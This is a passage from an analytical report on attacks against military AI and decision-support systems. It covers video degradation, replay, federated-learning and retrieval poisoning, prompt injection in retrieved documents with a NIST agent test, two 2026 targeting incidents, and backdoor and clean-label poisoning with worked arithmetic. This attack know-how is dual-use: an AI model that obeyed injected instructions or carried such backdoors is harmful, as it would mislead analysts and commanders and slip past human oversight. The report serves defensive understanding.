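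O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, measured this on 50 surveillance videos, with 5,790 frames that they had labelled. They compressed each video to five levels and ran a detector called YOLOv5 on the results. Their score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

| Average data rate (megabits per second) | F₁ score |
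|---|---|
| 2.32 | 0.89 |
| 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 0.12 | 0.76 |

The detector tolerated a cut to about a seventh of the original data rate, but its accuracy fell quickly below that. Accuracy dropped most for small objects, fast-moving objects and dark scenes, while large vehicles were still detected well. These averages come from cameras such as CCTV and dashcams, and may be too optimistic for drone video, where vehicles are often small. On drone images, *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022) found that a compression setting that nearly halved the file size in one dataset lowered mean average precision by about 5.3%.

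Heavy compression hurts the model by introducing blocks and smears that were rare in the training images and by destroying information. Training on similarly damaged images can help the model handle the blocks and smears, but it can't recover the lost information. O'Byrne and colleagues added 22,571 artificially degraded images to the training set and improved the F₁ score on highly compressed footage by at most 1%, which suggests that lost information was the larger problem.

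Lost packets do a different kind of damage. If part of a keyframe is missing, the decoder applies later differences to a faulty image, and the error spreads and moves with the scene. Suppose a keyframe takes 30 packets and the link loses each packet independently with probability *p*. The chance that the whole keyframe arrives is

(1 − p)³⁰

This is about 97% at a loss rate of 0.1% and about 23% at 4.77%, so small losses can spoil most of a video.

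Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, simulated a link with 4.77% packet loss and a capacity of 0.57 megabits per second, values measured on a Wi-Fi connection between Nepal and India. In the worst case, action-recognition accuracy on video fell from 69.4% to 23.4%. They scored only videos that still played, so the figure leaves out the worst damage. In separate tests, object tracking began to deteriorate once packet loss exceeded 0.1%. Training on artificially altered video recovered at most about three percentage points where the picture was badly corrupted, and it worked poorly on videos that lost their final frames.

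The same problem appears in aerial networks. *SkyHaul* (2020) measures detection accuracy on high-resolution drone video against the undamaged recording. It reports 97% accuracy when a fast link delivered the video and as little as 10% when a slower system lost frame data. None of these tests involved an adversary. They show how much harm a given amount of data loss can do, but not how much transmitter power a jammer would need to cause that loss.

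### Can a damaged picture be worse than none?

*Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) tested language models with multiple-choice questions about drone videos, such as whether several people had converged on one spot. A version that could process images answered 64.7% correctly from the original frames and 59.6% from video compressed to 100 kilobits per second. At 10 kilobits per second it scored 49.8%, below the 57.4% a text-only version scored from the questions alone.

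In that comparison, however, nearly half the questions asked about periods when nothing had happened, for which the right answer was always "no". The text-only model scored 82.6% on those questions and only 34.9% on the rest, which suggests a habit of answering "no" rather than skill. The result is still a reason not to assume that a poor picture is always better than none.

Xu's alternative is to run the detector on the drone and send short records of events, averaging 25 bytes, before any pictures. On the development videos, a model that read these records still answered 72.4% of questions correctly over a link of 0.3 kilobits per second. On new videos, however, records from the onboard detector were no more useful than receiving nothing, and on a small onboard computer the system missed most events. One feature would still help against jamming, which is that the drone sends a separate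 record when it cannot determine whether an event occurred. An operator can then distinguish uncertain cases from those where nothing happened, although a missing record could mean either that nothing happened or that the link failed.

A compromise is to send low-quality video with a few sharp still images of important objects. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) tested this on 60 frames of one drone sequence. The stills used between 1.5% and 3.1% of the data, but the version that used the least data slightly lowered the classifier's average confidence. The pilot measured confidence rather than correctness, so it can't show whether stills would restore a detector's performance on a jammed link.

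### Altering messages and inserting new ones

Encryption alone doesn't reliably stop an adversary from changing a message that he can't read. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message *m* with a bit of a secret stream *s*, using an operation written ⊕ that gives 1 when the two bits differ. The encrypted message is c = m ⊕ s. If the adversary changes it by a pattern *d*, the receiver decrypts

(c ⊕ d) ⊕ s = m ⊕ d

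and gets the original message with the same bits changed. In compressed video this would mostly produce garbage. In a detection message with a fixed layout, changing one bit of a coordinate could move a truck by a kilometre. An authentication tag exposes any such change.

Authentication adds proportionally more data to short messages. A 16-byte tag makes one of Xu's 25-byte records 64% larger, though the record is still tiny compared with a video frame. The tag is worth the extra bytes because a single forged record could report an event that never took place.

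If the link has good authentication, an adversary who wants to alter the data has to steal a key, or reach the data before the sender computes the authentication tag or after the receiver checks it. This usually means breaking into the aircraft's computer or the ground network. RAND points out that such an intruder could do more destructive things. This suggests that subtle tampering is seldom the intruder's best choice, but RAND does not draw that conclusion and calls digital manipulation a large attack surface.

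Whether subtle tampering is worthwhile depends largely on how long it stays hidden. Suppose a day of tampering is worth *v* to the adversary and the defender has a constant probability *q* of discovering it each day. The tampering lasts 1/q days on average, so it beats a single destructive attack worth *D* when

v/q > D

If wiping a server is worth as much to an intruder as 60 days of tampering, tampering is the better choice only if the daily chance of discovery is below 1/60, about 1.7%. A false negative may be worth little in peacetime but a great deal during an offensive. The intruder can also do both, by hiding vehicles until the offensive begins and then wiping the server. In that case, the option of wiping the server is a reason not to tamper only if tampering is likely to get him expelled before he can wipe it.

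The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that AI systems were quickly getting better at carrying out cyber intrusions without human help. This weakens any assumption that network access will remain too scarce for adversaries to use it for tampering.

An intruder often has simpler options than altering pixels. If he can reach the model's list of detections, he can delete a truck from it without knowing anything about the model. If he wants information, he can copy the video and change nothing, which leaves less evidence. Altering pixels makes most sense when he can reach the frames but not the model's output, or when a person watches the same video and would notice a missing truck. A faint, computed change to the pixels could mislead the model without alarming that person.

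An intruder who can edit frames avoids most of the problems with printing and altitude described earlier, but may still have to deal with compression. O'Byrne and colleagues suggest that their detector did slightly better on lightly compressed video because the codec removed noise. The same process could weaken a faint disturbance added before the drone compresses the frame.

### Replaying genuine data

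An adversary can record a drone's video of an empty road and transmit it the next day while a convoy passes, without decrypting it. If the keys have not changed and the receiver checks only each packet's authentication tag, it accepts the recording, because a genuine drone produced every packet. The adversary also has to block the live video, or the receiver will get both.

The model's output is correct for the recording, which shows an empty road. Because the recording looks like ordinary video from that camera, software that checks for unusual inputs is unlikely to flag it.

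A counter stops a simple replay, because the receiver rejects any packet whose number it has already passed. New keys for each flight make recordings from earlier flights useless. A time-stamp lets the receiver reject old messages, but the receiver must allow for ordinary delay. On Xu's link of 10 kilobits per second, a video frame was half a second old when it arrived, while an event record took 0.05 seconds. A limit of five seconds would leave room for slow links, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 69 metres in that time. An adversary could exploit this allowance by delaying the video.

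Time-stamps also depend on accurate clocks. Many systems set their clocks by satellite navigation, and a spoofer can change a receiver's time without changing its position. If false signals set a ground station's clock back by an hour, an hour-old recording may pass the age check. A counter still catches the recording if restarts don't reset the count. Neither check helps if the adversary feeds old frames into the drone's computer before the computer applies the tag, because it then marks them as new.

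### Machines that learn from one another

In federated learning, many machines train copies of a model on their own data and send a server the changes to the weights, called updates. The server combines the updates and sends back the improved model. The data never crosses the link, which helps when capacity is scarce or the data is secret.

The simplest way to combine updates is to average them. For one weight θ and *n* machines, the server computes

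θ_new = θ + (1/n) Σ u_i

where u_i is the update from machine *i*. Suppose nine honest machines each send an update of 1.0 and a captured one sends −20. The mean is

(9 × 1.0 − 20)/10 = −1.1

so one machine in ten has reversed the direction of learning. It could produce any other mean *a* by sending 10a − 9.

The median is harder to move. Sorted by size, the ten updates are −20 followed by nine values of 1.0. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, so it remains 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the −20 were −20,000.

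In practice, honest machines send different updates because they train on different images. Suppose nine honest machines send updates from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, with a median of 1.0. If a captured machine also sends 0.6, the median falls to 0.95. If three captured machines do so, it falls to 0.85. A filter that discards extreme values would keep these false updates because they match an honest one.

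A single shift of this size does little harm, but the attacker can repeat it in every round and choose the direction separately for each weight. Honest machines partly correct the damage, because they calculate their next updates from the shifted model. They correct a backdoor less, because none of their images contains the trigger, so the false behaviour causes no errors on their data.

The median can also suppress useful information. If nine drones train over forest and one over desert, the desert drone's update may look just like an attack, and it will have little effect on the median. To protect each machine's data, some federated systems show the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't compute a median without a more elaborate method. Authentication doesn't stop false updates from a captured drone, because the drone holds a genuine key and can put a valid tag on them.

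### False messages in shared perception

Vehicles can also share what they detect, so that one can learn about a truck that a building hides from its own sensors. They may send lists of objects, or they may send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a model produces partway through its calculation. The receiving vehicle combines the feature map with its own before it looks for objects.

In *LR-V2X*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when parts of these maps go missing. The gaps give a map statistical properties that were absent from the receiving model's training data. On DAIR-V2X, a collection of real road data, a vehicle using only its own sensors scored a mean average precision of 59.3%. With complete messages and the team's new method, it scored 76.2%. With 90% of the packets missing, the new method still scored 66.9%, but another method, which the team had rebuilt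 for the comparison, fell to 43.2%, well below the score with the vehicle's own sensors alone.

On a second dataset, three of the eight methods tested did worse at 90% loss than a vehicle on its own. Larger messages gave some protection. At that loss rate, an 8-megabyte map still delivers about 819 kilobytes, while a 128-kilobyte map delivers about 13. Compression that helps a message fit through a jammed link can therefore make each lost packet more damaging.

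The packets in this experiment went missing at random, and no hostile vehicle took part. A hostile sender could do at least as much harm by withholding the same amount of the map, because it could choose the most damaging parts to omit. It could also falsify what it sends. In an object list, it could report a tank that doesn't exist or omit a real one. In a feature map, it could send numbers computed to mislead the receiver's model, which would be an evasion attack that doesn't require printing a patch or changing the scene. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often either kind of deception would succeed.

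The receiver can compare a message with its own view where the two overlap. But messages are most valuable when they describe places the receiver can't observe, and there it has nothing to compare them with. A third vehicle helps if it has a clear view of the same place, but its report counts for less if it only repeats another vehicle's message.

Repairing lost data creates a similar difficulty. The method that Yang and colleagues propose uses the receiver's own view to fill gaps in a partner's map, which improved the method's performance considerably. However, the repaired map is no longer independent evidence. If the receiver has missed a truck, the repair may reproduce that mistake in the partner's map, and data-fusion software could treat the two maps as agreeing.

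### Sending a new model to the drones

Forces have good reason to protect model updates more strictly than video, because a false model affects every answer until somebody replaces it, while a false video frame affects only the model's answer for that frame.

The usual protection is a digital signature, which works like an authentication tag but uses two keys. The developer signs the model file with a private key, and each drone checks the signature with a public key. An enemy who captures a drone finds only the public key and can't sign a false model for the others. The signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but a model corrupted in storage before signing also passes the check.

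An adversary can instead replay an old, correctly signed model. If he has found a patch that fools version 3, he will want the drones to go back to version 3 after the developers release version 4. The signature on version 3 is still valid, so each drone also has to check the version number and refuse to install an older model. This rule stops developers from reinstalling the old version when they need to withdraw a faulty new model quickly, but they can sign the old weights again under a higher number.

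Blocking an update may be easier than forging one. Xing and colleagues list jamming and message interception among the ways to stop a machine from receiving critical updates. Even without interference, a 100-megabyte model file takes about 2.2 hours to cross a 100-kilobit-per-second link. If interference prevents delivery, the drone keeps the weakness that the update was meant to remove. Loading models by cable between flights avoids the radio link, but the fix then has to wait until the drone lands.

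Signing a model update doesn't keep its contents secret, so if the force sends updates unencrypted, an eavesdropper obtains the weights and can prepare white-box attacks. He can also test his existing adversarial patches on the old and new versions to learn which ones the defender has found and which still work.

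## How can outside data mislead a decision-support system already in service?

A decision-support system takes in some data from outside the force's own network, such as commercial satellite pictures, ship positions, news stories and social-media posts. Anyone can publish some of this material, so an adversary may not need to break the authentication on a drone's radio link to mislead the system.

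### What the Maven Smart System combines

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for tasks ranging from targeting to command and control. The system combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. Armed forces and intelligence services collect some of the data themselves, from sensors, intercepted signals and human informants. They add commercial and open-source material because these systems generally work better with more data.

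To combine the inputs, the software must identify which records describe the same thing. A radar detection, a ship's broadcast position and an entry in a port's files may each carry a time, a place and a name. If these roughly match, the software can join them into one combined record. A false record that matches a real ship's time and place then appears beside genuine ones, which makes it more believable.

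Adding sources improves coverage but gives an adversary more ways to insert false data, and the balance depends on how many sources must agree. Suppose ten sources cover a field. Each has a 30% chance of detecting a truck that is there and a 1% chance of reporting one that isn't, and their errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if an adversary plants a report of the same nonexistent truck in two of the ten sources.

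| Sources that must agree | Real truck reported | False truck reported by chance | False truck reported after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Two | 85% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Three | 62% | 0.01% | 7.7% |

Requiring two sources nearly eliminates chance errors but doesn't stop an adversary who can plant false reports in two feeds. Requiring three helps, but the system then misses more than a third of the real trucks. It also helps only if none of the other eight sources copies the false reports, and news sites copy each other constantly.

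Open feeds already contain deliberate falsehoods. The US Coast Guard boarded the tanker Skipper in December 2025, and SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* found that the ship had been falsifying the position it broadcast. The crew was probably hiding its trade rather than attacking software, but any system that read the feed took in the false positions. Chinese troops train to target software deliberately by feeding junk or poisoned data into an opponent's pipeline, according to Singer and Graham (2025) in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. This is evidence of intent and practice, but not of how well the method would work.

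### Fabricated pictures and documents

Homeland Security Newswire points out that AI now supplies synthetic imagery and forged documents. To mislead a system with a fabricated satellite picture, an adversary has to get the picture into a feed the system uses. That is easy if the system collects images from social media, but it takes an intrusion or an insider if the images come directly from a satellite company's server.

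Suppose a forged picture posted online shows 20 missile launchers in a field that is actually empty. A perfect detector will report 20 launchers, and an analyst who checks the image will agree. The forgery works like a dummy tank but costs less. The forger could also add a faint, computed pattern meant to fool only the detector, though it would have to survive the resizing and compression that websites apply to images.

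How long the deception lasts depends on whether anyone can check it with a new observation. If the force's own satellite photographs an empty field the next morning, analysts will at least question whether the launchers were ever there. A false picture of a past event is harder to refute, because a new photograph of a port can't show whether a ship was there last week.

A forger may not need to generate anything. If someone puts a new date on a genuine photograph of launchers from last year, software will find no traces of synthesis in it. This is similar to replaying old drone video, except that a picture collected from the web usually has no counter or authentication tag that would reveal the reuse. A cargo manifest can also be authentic but contain false information, because the shipper supplies the description of the goods.

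### False text that a language model looks up

A language model learns nothing new after its training ends, so a system that uses one for current intelligence usually looks up documents first and gives them to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns the question into a list of numbers *q* and each stored passage into a list *d*, so that texts on the same subject get similar lists. It can then rank the passages by

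sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The model receives only the top few passages. The score measures whether a passage is about the question, and a false passage can score as high as a true one.

The adversary's text therefore has to rank above the genuine passages and then lead the model to the wrong answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this by adding five false passages for each targeted question to a database of millions of texts. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The millions of genuine texts gave little protection because the model read only a handful of passages, and most of those could be false.

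The test favoured the attacker, who knew the questions in advance, and it used models that are now old. A real adversary has to guess what analysts will ask, though some questions, such as "What is this ship carrying?", are easy to predict. He also has to get his passages into the collection that the system searches. If developers later train a model on the same text, the passages may also poison that model.

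### What do tests of the Pravda network show?

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social-media accounts. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, cites a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. The site also refers to follow-up work by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found popular chatbots citing web addresses associated with the network.

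Estimates of the effect vary widely. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 15 false claims from the network to ten chatbots and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Some prompts were leading questions, and others came from a tester posing as someone who wanted to spread the claim. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published an audit of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

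Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of these references to gaps in the available information, since the chatbots tended to cite the network on subjects that few reliable sources covered. Such gaps are more worrying for an intelligence service than for the public, because it may need to search for subjects that few people write about. A few false pages could dominate a search for the contents of a particular warehouse or the movements of an obscure freighter.

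None of these tests used a military system. ExecutiveGov says the Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, so the underlying models may be similar. But a version that searches only a classified library won't find a Pravda article unless someone has copied it there. Unless the tester controls the search, the chatbot tests can't separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. And a chatbot may cite a page in order to reject its claims, so a count of citations overstates how often the network succeeds.

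### When retrieved text contains an instruction

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it has retrieved as one stretch of text. Developers train it to follow the instructions and treat the documents as information, but it can confuse the two. In prompt injection, an adversary exploits this by writing an instruction into a document that the model will read.

An ordinary false page about a ship might claim that its cargo is harmless, but a page with an injected instruction could tell the model to leave the ship out of its summary, whatever the other documents contain. The attack exploits the model's learned behavior, and an analyst who read the page would probably find the instruction odd and ignore it. The adversary can also hide the instruction in a part of the file that people seldom open.

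The damage an injected instruction could do depends on what the system allows the model to do. If the model only writes summaries, the result is a bad summary. ExecutiveGov describes two experiments, one in which a document caused ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account and one in which researchers hijacked a smart-home system. If a military model could send messages or direct a drone's camera, an injected instruction might cause it to send a message or move the camera.

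In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a controlled test of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and files. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and performed simulated office tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest attack the testers developed for this model succeeded in 81%. A low attack success rate on a published test may therefore show only that the test's attacks are out of date.

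The testers also repeated their attacks, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Over 25 attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate after 25 would be

1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 100%

so the model evidently resisted some malicious tasks much more consistently than others. Newer models may resist better, and the office tasks were not military ones. But an adversary who publishes a page on the web gets a new attempt whenever a system reads it, at no extra cost.

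### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that an AI tool had helped produce the report. The original information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express. An analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report.

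Commanders received a report that was formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and they treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and a boarding team was preparing when officials examined the intelligence more closely, learned how the analyst had produced the report, and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war.

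No account of the incident reports tampering, and it should be read as an error. The cause is unclear because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Commercial and official tools may differ little. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* quotes a former US official who told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The same article cites a source who said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

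The accounts differ on how the chatbot got its material, which affects how an outsider could have misled it. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot both the classified intercepts and the open-source details. According to The Maritime Executive, the chatbot drew on both itself. If it searched for the open-source material, someone might have influenced its answer by planting a false page where it searched. If the analyst selected everything, an outsider could have influenced the answer only through the documents the analyst chose, such as the manifest.

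The press coverage also shows how one claim can look like several. At least five outlets retold CNN's report, and a retrieval system could give a model all six articles as if they confirmed one another. Homeland Security Newswire's version adds that the nuclear parts were supposedly on their way to Iran, which the other retellings don't mention. A model comparing the six articles might count that detail as new evidence.

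### An outdated target record at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a neighbouring military compound. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

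The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intend to withhold it until after the US elections. The most detailed account comes from officials directly involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. They described outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and excessive reliance on AI. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this failure went beyond negligence, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

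Evidence that the record was wrong had existed for years. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, personnel reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

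The site went into Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became a recommended target for the first day of the war. Preparing a target list once took staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some personnel at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, the officials said. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

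The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account, citing three of CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in different software or to different people. Better software might have helped if staff expected a warning that never came, but it would have done little if officials were already dismissing warnings.

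Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blame humans rather than AI for the strike on the Iranian school, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, also sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports. The published evidence supports them on the origin of the error, since the record was wrong before any AI processed it. But the software still mattered, because it helped staff prepare targets faster than they could check them, and some staff trusted it to do a check they were responsible for.

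### Why several checks can pass the same false record

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets. If each of *k* checks has an independent chance *c* of catching a false record, the chance that the record passes them all is (1 − c)^k. With three checks that each catch 80% of false records, this is 0.8%.

Now suppose that, for a share *s* of false records, every reviewer consults the source that contains the error. Those records always pass, so the overall chance becomes

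P = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)^k

If *s* is 10%, P is about 10.7% with three checks and 10.1% with four. Even a hundred checks would not bring it below 10%. One reviewer who checks a different source, such as a new satellite image, helps more than many who reread the record.

At Minab, a lawyer could correctly conclude that a Revolutionary Guard facility was a lawful target, and a planner could correctly match a weapon to the coordinates, without either finding the school. In the Chinese ship case, commanders relied on a report whose central claim came from one chatbot answer. Officials caught the mistake by checking how the analyst had reached that claim.

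An adversary could exploit the same weakness by planting a false record in a source that many reviewers share. This is hard to do in a classified database and much easier in an open feed. The adversary could also make an existing record out of date, for example by moving a headquarters while the old building stays on the target list.

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that these functions have already caught some anomalies. How much they help will depend on what they compare. Checking a record's age is useful only if the date shows when someone last looked at the site, because a reviewer who reapproves an old entry without looking again can make it appear current. Comparing the entry with a recent image would be a stronger check, if the image comes from a source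 the adversary has not also compromised.

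## How does tampering with stored training data or model files change a model?

A false entry in a training store changes the model, which then repeats the error on new images that the adversary never touched. The effect is wider than that of a false entry in an intelligence database, which misleads the people and software that read it. An adversary who can overwrite the finished model file can change the weights directly, without needing the training data.

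### Poisoning as two nested problems

The developer's algorithm looks for the weights θ that minimise the total error on whatever the store contains. If *D* is the honest data and *P* is the set of records an attacker has inserted, training produces

θ*(P) = argmin_θ Σ_{(x,y) in D or P} L(f_θ(x), y)

where argmin means the value of θ that makes the sum smallest. The attacker's own problem is wrapped around this one:

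P* = argmax_{P in C} A(θ*(P))

Here *A* measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker's aim, and *C* is the range of insertions he can make, for instance no more than 25 records. He cannot set θ directly, so he has to choose data and predict what θ training will produce from it.

Suppose a program reduces each radar detection to one brightness value. Decoys average 2 and real launchers average 8, and the store holds 100 examples of each. A simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages, at 5, and calls anything above it a launcher. The attacker then adds 25 records with the value 10 and the label "decoy". The average for decoys becomes

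(100 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 125 = 3.6

and the boundary moves to (3.6 + 8)/2 = 5.8. The model now misses a launcher at 5.5, which it would have caught before.

For a model this simple, the attacker can solve his problem by hand. To hide a launcher at 5.5 he has to push the boundary past 5.5, which means pushing the decoy average past 3. With *m* inserted records of value *v*, that requires

m > 100/(v − 3)

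Fifteen records are enough at a value of 10, and six at a value of 20. More extreme records each do more damage but are easier to notice.

The change would barely lower the score on an ordinary accuracy test. If both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving the boundary from 5 to 5.8 raises the share of launchers missed about tenfold, from about 0.13% to about 1.4%. Accuracy on an untampered test set with equal numbers of each class drops only from 99.9% to 99.3%.

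With a neural network, the attacker can't try every candidate *P*, because each trial means training a network. He also seldom knows all of *D*. Many attacks therefore rely on a fixed method that tends to work whatever the rest of the data looks like.

### From general damage to a hidden trigger

An attacker who only wants a worse model can scramble labels at random. This general degradation is the easiest poisoning to notice, since the model does badly on ordinary tests, but the force still loses time finding the cause. The launcher example is a targeted error because the damage falls on one kind of object, but the model misses every launcher between 5 and 5.8, including any that the force uses to test it.

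A backdoor avoids this by making the error depend on a trigger. Suppose the classifier also receives a second number, *t*, which is 1 if the object carries an orange panel and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker inserts launchers that carry the panel and bear the label "decoy". Training can now fit every record by computing

x − 6t

and leaving the boundary at 5. A launcher at 8 with a panel scores 2, so the model calls it a decoy. Honest records have no panel, so the extra term never affects them and the model passes its tests.

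Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that attackers had the most room to hide a backdoor, or trojan, in networks with far more weights than a simple task needs. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, along with accuracy on clean images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of classifier on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two public sets of small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The attack success rate was between 97% and 100%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points on the clothing,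 when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data. That much poison is unlikely to go unnoticed in a military data store, and such simple images are easy to attack, so the experiment mainly confirms that a backdoor has little effect on clean accuracy.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

A reviewer checking the stored training data might notice launchers labelled as decoys. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because, as defined in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), the poisoned data would pass a manual check that its labels are correct. For example, the attacker adds an orange panel to pictures of real decoys and leaves the label "decoy" unchanged. The model learns that the panel is a strong sign of a decoy, and in wartime it may classify a launcher with a panel as a decoy.

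This attack is harder to carry out successfully because the model can already recognise most decoys without the panel, so it learns to rely on the panel less. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) therefore selects images of the target class that are hard for a model to classify, where the trigger is a more useful clue. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports success rates of 86% to 94% for its own method, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

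Removing this kind of poison is difficult too. *SAGE* (2026) tests a method that cleans a training set by comparing its records with verified examples. The test used four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that RAND used. Each attack altered 500 pictures, which was 10% of one class and 1% of the training set. After cleaning and training, the triggers still worked on 13.1% to 46.2% of test images, depending on the attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A rival method, FLARE, suppressed three of the four attacks better, but its models classified only 46% to 55% of clean images correctly, compared with about 93% to 95% with SAGE.

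Clean-label poisoning also suits the crew that drives past a camera, because it doesn't depend on an annotator making a mistake. If the crew displays decoys with orange panels where enemy drones will film them, and the annotators correctly label them as decoys, the model learns the false rule that orange panels indicate a decoy. No published case shows anyone doing this. The adversary would need to supply enough of the training images and have decoys that the annotators recognise but the model sometimes doesn't.

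### Triggers in aerial images

The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits Brewer and colleagues with the first study of backdoors in satellite-image classifiers. It also describes a later method by Dräger and colleagues that splits an image into coarse and fine detail, blends the trigger into the result, and filters out the trigger's fine detail so that people can't see it. An invisible trigger is useful to an intruder who can edit images after the sensor has taken them, but a truck crew needs a trigger that a camera can record.

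Some types of trigger work much better than others. A 2024 competition used one image classifier that had 16 backdoors and was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The success rates that Reese and colleagues reproduce fall into distinct groups.

| Type of trigger | Examples | Number tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | Smiley face, green star | 4 | 92–98% |
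| Visual style applied to the image | Jaguar print, wood grain | 4 | 82–100% |
| Everyday object in the scene | Fork, potted plant | 8 | 18–43% |

The everyday objects are the closest equivalent to something a crew might leave on a vehicle, and they averaged only 33%. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker's aim. If each of ten views gave an independent 33% chance, a crew would cause at least one false alarm 98% of the time but would almost never stay hidden in all ten. Views from one pass are not independent, as the video of patched vehicles showed, but hiding still requires a far more reliable trigger than causing a false alarm.

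A physical backdoor trigger can be large and plain, because the attacker chooses the pattern and then trains the model to respond to it. This gives it an advantage over an adversarial patch, which often depends on detail too fine for a high camera to record. A one-metre panel would be about 18 pixels wide in an image from the simulated drone camera at 40 metres, where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The trigger still has to work from different angles and in different light, and none of the ImageNet results measure that for a vehicle outdoors.

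### The study of 250 documents

Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training set, which implied that larger training sets were safer. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption on language models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

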